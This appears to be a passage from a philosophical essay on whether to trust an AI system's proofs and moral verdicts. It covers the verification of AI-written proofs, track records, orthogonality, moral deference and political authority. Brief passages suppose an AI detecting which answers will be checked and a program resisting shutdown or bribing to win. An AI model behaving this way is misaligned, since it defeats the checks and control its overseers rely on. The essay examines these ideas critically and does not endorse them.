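When Lean accepts a proof, readers have very good reason to believe that the theorem, as written in Lean, follows from the axioms. They still need to know whether the Lean version matches what mathematicians meant. In an exchange in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, a reader noticed a typo in an algebra problem from an earlier OpenAI project. Someone had typed "f" instead of "g", which applied a formula to the wrong function and made the problem much easier. The model gave a valid proof of the mistyped statement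 instead of the intended one.

Experts had already written the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. With a new theorem, someone who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and its definitions to check that they match the intended claim. Readers who don't know the subject must trust that person, so they face Socrates' problem again, though reading a statement usually takes much less work than checking a long proof.

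A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The chatbot used the right factors in its translation, so Lean accepted the proof even though the written version was wrong.

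They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI had published in September. For example, one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version uses five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different proof from the one in the paper. Readers can therefore have good reason to believe the theorem and still need to check the paper before learning from it.

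Results without a Lean proof depend on human reviewers or on other AI systems. The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others. News reports disagree about who found the problems. Infobae's November article credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit found the problems.

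Mathematicians have since checked only part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI-based checking tool, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after correction.

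The best-known result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs that matter for the distribution of primes, have real part exactly 1/2. One October manuscript claimed to prove that none has a real part above 7/8, and another gave a weaker limit of 11/12. The headline summary of Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described the proof as "unpacked by human experts". *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that the mathematician Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques had contributed to the work, believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct but was still reviewing it with others in late October. The proof of the full hypothesis in November established both limits, since 1/2 is below each of them, but it did not show that the October manuscripts had proved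 them correctly.

The collection can't serve as a track record for the model. The theorems with Lean proofs don't show how often the model is wrong, because a false theorem would not normally have a Lean proof. To estimate how many of the other results are right, mathematicians would need to check a random sample of them. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants it to publish the failures too. Readers don't need this information to believe a theorem whose proof they have checked, but they do need it to judge how far to trust the model's next unchecked proof.

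### Questions nobody can check

We can measure a judge's reliability only on questions whose answers we can check, but people most want an authority on questions they can't check. Better machines may make this problem worse. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". If those methods do little for questions that nobody can test, M's measured record will improve much faster than its answers to those questions.

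M's admirers could reply that many answers can be checked later. In September nobody could have confirmed that the zeta function had no zeros beyond 7/8, but by the end of November anyone could run the programs. If M has answered 1,000 questions whose answers seemed impossible to check at the time, and 950 of those answers later proved right, that is a good reason to believe its next answer to a question of the same kind. This reasoning works for eclipses and new medicines. It doesn't work for questions that are never settled, because none of the 1,000 was of that kind. It also assumes that M can't detect which of its answers people will eventually check, whereas Volkswagen's cars could detect when they were being tested.

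Agreement among independent sources can be strong evidence even if nobody can check the answer directly. If two strangers separately give you the same ten-digit telephone number for a restaurant, it is probably right, because there are billions of wrong numbers they could have given. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence, since two people who answered by tossing coins would agree half the time.

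The sources must also make their mistakes independently, and separate checks don't guarantee that. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with models from Anthropic and OpenAI found nothing wrong with an early draft. OSVerify then found an error, even though it used an older OpenAI model than one of those that had missed it. If each round had independently had an even chance of catching the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been 1 in 4,096. Either the error was very hard for any of these models to find, or they shared a blind spot. One example doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a dozen clean reports may provide little more evidence than one.

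To learn whether two sources tend to make the same mistakes, we have to know which of their answers are wrong. In mathematics, we can often check this with Lean. But if M and five other models all deny that life has a purpose, we can't tell whether they found the truth independently or took the same view from the same books.

A novice can't tell from a disagreement between models which one is right. Lee asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about the October manuscripts, and its reply described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". Another OpenAI model had produced that result, so a reader who didn't know the mathematics would have needed a better check to decide between them.

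The remaining option is to extrapolate from easier questions. Suppose M answers 99 per cent of undergraduate problems correctly, 97 per cent of graduate problems and 94 per cent of research problems that mathematicians have already solved. Mathematicians could reasonably expect M to do fairly well on slightly harder problems, and could test that forecast whenever somebody solved one. The forecast could still fail if the new problems needed a skill that the old ones didn't, just as KataGo's victories didn't reveal its weakness to the ring attack.

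A moral or metaphysical question may not be a harder version of any question on which people have scored M. To extrapolate from those scores to a question about the purpose of life, we would need a series of questions that gradually became more like it, each with an answer we could establish independently, and nobody has such a series.

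## Moral truth and the right to decide

The eighth claim, that M may settle moral questions and decide what we are to do, combines knowing what is right with being entitled to impose it. Either is possible without the other. A priest may be right that a law is unjust without being entitled to repeal it, and a parliament may be entitled to pass an unjust law.

### Intelligence and goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence need not make a machine morally better. Bostrom (2012) states the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, one pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be highly skilled in these ways even if its only final goal were to count the grains of sand on the Philippine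 island of Boracay.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often misuse it as evidence that hostile machines are likely. In *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version, that people who can build a machine of human-level intelligence could give it any of a very wide range of goals, including good ones.

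The thesis also concerns motives, so it leaves open what a superintelligence would know. A swindler can know that it is wrong to rob pensioners. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, M could know every moral truth and not care. But Bostrom points out that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Moral beliefs might motivate a machine somewhat but be outweighed by a stronger desire, or a brilliant planner might lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts fully. The machine could still tell us what is right in the first case but not in the second.

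In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that intelligence would make a machine good only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them made the agent act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold. Someone who only wants moral advice from the machine doesn't need the last condition, because a doctor who smokes can still give good advice about smoking. But the machine would have to be willing to share what it knew, and one that cared only about counting sand would tell us the truth about morality only when that helped it count.

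### Whether a clever machine would question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think this is true of general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do. The second premise is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which they think is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching whatever goal one already has. People can reflect on their goals and give them up for moral reasons, so a machine that surpassed us in general intelligence should be able to do so too.

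Müller and Cannon use an imagined Go program to question whether instrumental intelligence alone is enough to make a machine dangerous. To threaten anyone, the program would have to consider more than the board and notice, for example, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. They ask why a machine that can think of all this should be unable to think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

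Häggström replies that the machine could consider the thought but would have no reason to accept it, because it would judge any new goal by its present one. If a machine that wants to make paperclips is asked whether it should protect ecosystems instead, it will work out which choice leads to more paperclips, and will nearly always keep its goal. Häggström admits that this argument is partly circular. It assumes that a machine keeps its final goal unless changing it would serve that goal. People who think that anyone who knows the moral truth will be moved by it reject that assumption.

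Even if Müller and Cannon are right, this gives M's admirers little support, because a machine that asks moral questions may still answer them badly. People have reflected on their goals for thousands of years and still disagree. Müller and Cannon themselves think that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might come to accept this view. If M announced that conclusion, we could not tell from its ability to reflect whether it had understood something we have missed or made a terrible mistake.

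### An argument that superintelligence would be ethical

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) gives a reason to expect more than reflection. Programmers can spell out only the simplest goals in advance. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper. A machine with a complicated goal will therefore have to learn what its goal is. But learning seems to require a standard of success, and then meeting that standard looks like the machine's real goal all along. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, so that the machine fits its beliefs and aims together and can revise any of them. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want from life.

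Petersen then argues that coherence leads to concern for others. Software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so the machine would find no sharp distinction between its own future self and another machine that carried on its project. It would also see that its designers had started the project, and that their aims had come partly from other people. It would therefore consult everyone's aims when settling its own. Petersen thinks that ethical reasoning consists of reconciling everyone's aims in this way, and that a superintelligence would be exceptionally good at it.

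The step backward to the designers is the weakest. People know that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it spreads genes, yet many use contraception without feeling that their aims have become incoherent. M could likewise learn exactly what its designers wanted and treat this only as a fact about its history. Coherence also doesn't guarantee kindness. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen also concedes that his argument doesn't cover machines whose goals are simple enough to program directly, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

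### If morality depends on us

If there are no moral truths independent of us, the orthogonality thesis is easier to defend, because a clever machine would have no such truths to discover and be motivated by.

Müller and Cannon's argument faces a more serious objection. They accept that if all goals were equally good, no machine could reason its way to a better one. They object that people who warn of AI risk neither state nor defend this assumption. However, someone can reject independent moral truths without thinking all goals equally good. Häggström is highly sceptical of such truths, yet says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. We can still show someone that their goal rests on a factual mistake or conflicts with something they care about more. But this kind of criticism depends on what the person already cares about, so it would give a machine whose only goal was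 to make paperclips no reason to change that goal.

Petersen's account is weakened least, since it holds that ethical reasoning works on the aims that people and machines actually have. M might be very good at such reasoning. But the facts it would need are facts about us, and there might be several equally coherent ways to reconcile what we want. M would then have to choose one, and nobody has given it the authority to do so.

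### Why moral deference seems worse than deference about chemistry

Even if M does know more about right and wrong than we do, many people would find it odd to take its word. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, compare Luc, who believes that Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert told him so, with John, who believes that eating meat is permissible because someone he regards as a moral expert told him so. Only John's belief seems suspect. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath argues that this difference should trouble anyone who believes in independent moral facts. If such facts exist and some people know them better than others, deferring about them should be no stranger than deferring about geography or chemistry.

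The oddness appears only in what McGrath calls pure moral deference, where the adviser knows no more about the non-moral facts than the person asking and is no less biased or tired. Davia and Palmira describe a man who wants to give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar and asks a friend who works in the field which one that is, and a teacher who dislikes a disruptive student and asks a colleague to suggest the grade. Neither request is odd. But it would be odd if the man slapped a colleague at a seminar and his only defence was that a friend had told him slapping was permissible in the circumstances.

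Alison Hills explains this by arguing that deference does not provide moral understanding. In her best-known example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat, begins to wonder whether it is wrong, and accepts a reliable friend's word that it is. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. As Sliwa summarises Hills's view in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, moral understanding consists of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. Someone who takes a chemist's word that a liquid is poisonous usually only has to avoid drinking it, but Eleanor will soon face new questions, such as whether she may eat oysters, that her friend's verdict does not help her answer. Hills also thinks that an action has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right.

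This explains why deference is second best, but not why we should avoid it. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Robert Howell imagines Google Morals, an app that answers every moral question correctly. He allows that people who could not easily find the answer themselves might almost always do better to defer, since otherwise they might do something impermissible, though it would still be better to know without asking. In *Testimony and moral understanding*, Chappell (2013) similarly objects to Hills that something can be less than ideal without being bad. Having the right answer may even help people find the reasons for it, as students sometimes work out a method from the answers at the back of the book.

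Sliwa thinks Hills's list of abilities is too narrow because it leaves out what people learn from their own experience. Someone who has been publicly humiliated may understand what is wrong with humiliating others in a way that no explanation had taught them. If Sliwa is right, a machine that had never suffered might explain cruelty well and still not fully understand it.

McGrath's own explanation is that nobody can check the answers to moral questions independently, so we would have to use our own moral judgement to tell whether an adviser was right. Davia and Palmira suggest instead that moral deference looks suspicious because it usually means deferring to an equal. On that view, nothing would be wrong with deferring to a machine that was a better moral judge, but we would still need a reason to believe that it was one.

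### Deferring to avoid doing wrong

David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that deferring can be a duty. Other things being equal, we ought to minimise the risk of doing wrong, so if somebody else is more likely to be right about what we should do, we ought to defer to them. A surgeon who refused to consult a better-informed colleague because she wanted to understand the case herself would be putting her own understanding ahead of her patient. Enoch thinks the same can be true of someone who refuses to defer on a moral question. He explains the unease we still feel about moral deference by the feelings that go with moral judgement. We want people to respond to suffering, and someone who refrains from cruelty only because an expert has called it wrong isn't doing that.

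One of Enoch's examples also suggests a partial answer to McGrath. A man notices that he tends to support his country's wars when they begin and later conclude that they were unjust, while a friend has usually opposed the same wars from the start. If he has come to reject his own first opinion of four wars in ten, but his friend's first opinion of only one in ten, he has good reason to adopt his friend's opinion when the next war begins.

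This record shows how well the friend predicts what the man will later think. It is evidence about justice only if the man's later opinions are better than his earlier ones, which is plausible if he has learned more and calmed down. M could build a similar record by predicting which of our present moral opinions we will give up after years of thought. If morality depends on what we would accept on reflection, the accuracy of those predictions would be the right thing to measure.

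M would have to keep its predictions secret, however, because its advice might bring about the opinions it predicted. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and it argued for or against the sacrifice depending on the wording. They then showed people one of these answers and asked for their own view. Among the 767 people (41 per cent of participants) who correctly recalled the advice and its source, opinion moved in whichever direction ChatGPT had argued, even though the opposing answers could not both be right.

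### Ratings of machine advice

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues published a study that people sometimes cite as evidence that machines have moral expertise. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they first asked 501 American adults to rate moral explanations written by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other people. The raters found the model's explanations slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. The researchers then took 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah advises readers, and had GPT-4o answer the same letters. The 900 people who rated the advice, unaware that some of it came from a machine, judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

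The paper's title claims only that the model rivals an ethicist in "perceived moral expertise", and that is the most these ratings can show. The raters had no answer key and no special knowledge of ethics, so their scores for correctness record their opinions. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls it "wrongheaded" to suppose that people casually reading a reply judge better than a philosopher who has thought about it at length. Readers may also mark down good advice because it is unwelcome.

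Style may also have affected the ratings. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which the researchers thought could explain part of its lead. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* replies that the model's style produced this preference.

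Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) dealt with some of these problems in a later study, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of the style, and used 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release, so it could not have learned his answers to them. As well as laypeople and business students, they recruited academics and clergy with experience of ethical questions. Usefulness ratings for Appiah's and GPT-4's replies differed by only 0.11 on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. When participants saw both replies and had to choose, they picked GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The experts picked it about as often, but only 17 of them took part, too few to show whether they really preferred it.

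This is better evidence, because experienced advisers are more likely to notice a bad argument. It suggests that GPT-4 could write advice that such people respect. But usefulness is still a matter of opinion, and a panel and a model that learned from the same moral tradition may share its blind spots, such as the one most moral traditions once had about slavery.

### From being right to being in charge

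*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give doctors moral guidance from the judgements of a medical ethicist. The program could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so its builders had to choose whose judgement it would copy. People can't ignore a tax or a war the way they can ignore an advice column, so a government that gave such a program the force of law would have to justify that choice to everybody who disagreed with the ethicist.

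David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), divides the case for rule by those who know best into three claims: political questions have correct answers, some people know those answers better than others, and their knowledge gives them the right to rule. He is willing to grant the first two but rejects the third. He would reply "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" to anyone who infers a right to rule from superior knowledge, an inference he calls the expert/boss fallacy.

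Estlund thinks that nobody has the right to rule others without a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. Views that are too unreasonable or vicious do not qualify, but mistaken ones can, so a true claim can still fail the test. A believer might be right about what God wants, for example, but if qualified people can reject her religion, it cannot justify her power over them. Similarly, qualified people could disagree about who the moral experts are, even if there are some.

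One difficulty with the requirement is that somebody has to decide which points of view are qualified. A low standard lets one stubborn group block any government, while a high one may exclude anyone who disagrees with the philosopher applying it. Critics can also ask why equal votes should pass the test when rule by experts fails, since some apparently reasonable people object to equal votes too. Estlund answers that unequal votes need more justification because they make some people permanently subject to certain others, whereas under majority rule anyone may be in the majority next time.

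Plato held the opposite view. In the *Republic* he compares a democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm, though none has learned to navigate, and call the one true navigator a useless stargazer. The usual objection is that a navigator knows how to reach a port, but the owner decides which port to sail to. Plato would answer that philosophers know what is good, and so know which ports are worth reaching. His case therefore rests on moral knowledge, and a record in mathematics could not show that M has it. Even Plato did not think knowledge was enough to make power safe, so he also denied his rulers private property and families to keep them from having interests apart from the city's.

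Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) defends a modern version, epistocracy, in which political power depends partly on knowledge. Brennan tries to avoid Estlund's fallacy by arguing that nobody should be subject to high-stakes decisions that others make incompetently, rather than that the well informed deserve to rule. It would be unjust to jail a defendant if the jury had ignored the evidence, and he thinks an ignorant electorate wrongs the people it governs in a similar way. In one of his schemes, everyone votes, takes a short test of political knowledge and reports their age, income and other demographic details. Statisticians then estimate how the same public would have voted if everyone had passed the test, and that estimate decides the election.

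The jury example supports less than Brennan needs, because showing that voters are incompetent doesn't by itself show who should replace them. When a court dismisses a juror for sleeping through the evidence, it calls another citizen rather than letting the detective who solved the case decide the verdict. Estlund adds that a group chosen for its education may have other features, perhaps unnoticed, that do more harm than its education does good. M could have such features too. Brennan can fairly answer that ordinary electorates also have biases, and that we should compare the results.

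Joseph Raz, whose account of authority Zagzebski adapted for beliefs, gives expertise more weight than Estlund does. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he argues that authority is there to serve the people subject to it, and is normally legitimate if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following its directives than by weighing those reasons yourself. For example, you already have reason not to poison yourself, so you do well to obey a competent agency's rules on which drugs are safe. Raz accepts that authority then varies from person to person, and that an expert pharmacologist may not be bound by those rules. He later added that acting well on the matter must be more important than deciding for yourself, which would probably exclude the choice of a husband.

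Stephen Darwall objects that doing better by following someone does not give them a right to command you. You might have more money in old age if you did whatever a certain financial adviser said, but you would not wrong her by ignoring her. Raz's test convincingly explains when it is wise to follow directions, but it does not settle whether anyone may enforce them, as governments do.

### A system that predicts deaths

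Imagine a city that can afford only one of two health budgets. A computer system predicts that budget A, which pays for heart clinics, will prevent 120 deaths a year, mostly of people in their eighties. It predicts that budget B, which pays for safer roads and better care of newborns, will prevent 100, mostly of children and young adults. Such predictions are hard to check, because a city that adopts one budget never sees what would have happened under the other. But suppose the city has tried both kinds of spending in randomly chosen districts, and the predictions proved accurate.

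If the council's only aim is to prevent as many deaths as it can, Raz's test supports deferring to the system. The councillors already have reason to keep residents alive, and they will save more of them by relying on its forecasts than on their own. Like the man who asked his friend about charities, they are not deferring on any moral question. An epidemiologist on the council who could forecast as well as the system would have no such reason to defer.

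But the councillors have reasons other than the number of deaths. If each person saved under A lives five more years and each person saved under B lives 60, A gains 600 years of life and B gains 6,000. The councillors may also have promised the clinics to a poor district that has waited years for them. Raz's test covers all the reasons that apply to the councillors, so a system that counts only deaths could be right about deaths every time and still lead them to act worse. To recommend a budget, it would need to know how much each of these reasons matters, and the trials in the districts cannot show that.

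Suppose the system's makers propose that it set the budget by law, without a vote. Estlund would ask what gives it the right to rule. One resident might accept every forecast but reasonably deny that a death at 85 counts the same as a death at five. Another might agree to count deaths equally but refuse to live under a ruler that nobody can remove. The system has no authority over them unless some justification is acceptable to both, and to everyone else with a qualified view. The council could instead vote to adopt whichever budget the system predicts will prevent more deaths. The system's output would then settle the budget, as an umpire's call settles a play, but its power would come from the vote, and a later council could take it back.

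Raz's and Estlund's accounts give different answers if the council makes a bad mistake. Suppose it announces that it wants to prevent as many deaths as possible, has no other reason to prefer B, and adopts B because nobody read the forecast. On Raz's account, the council's claim to obedience on this question is weaker, because everyone would serve the agreed aim better by following the system. He could still say that people should comply if the council usually does better than they would alone, or if a city cannot run on two budgets at once. On Estlund's account, the decision binds despite the careless vote, as long as the procedure behind it is acceptable to all qualified points of view and tends to do better than chance.

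A treasury clerk who had read the forecast could quietly move the money to A and prevent 20 more deaths a year. Most people would probably say that she should warn the council and, if it ignored her, the newspapers, but that she has no right to move the money. That judgement supports Estlund's view. It is harder to hold if moving the money would prevent 20,000 more deaths, and perhaps she should then move it. The number of lives would justify her action, but it would not follow that she or the system should set next year's budget.
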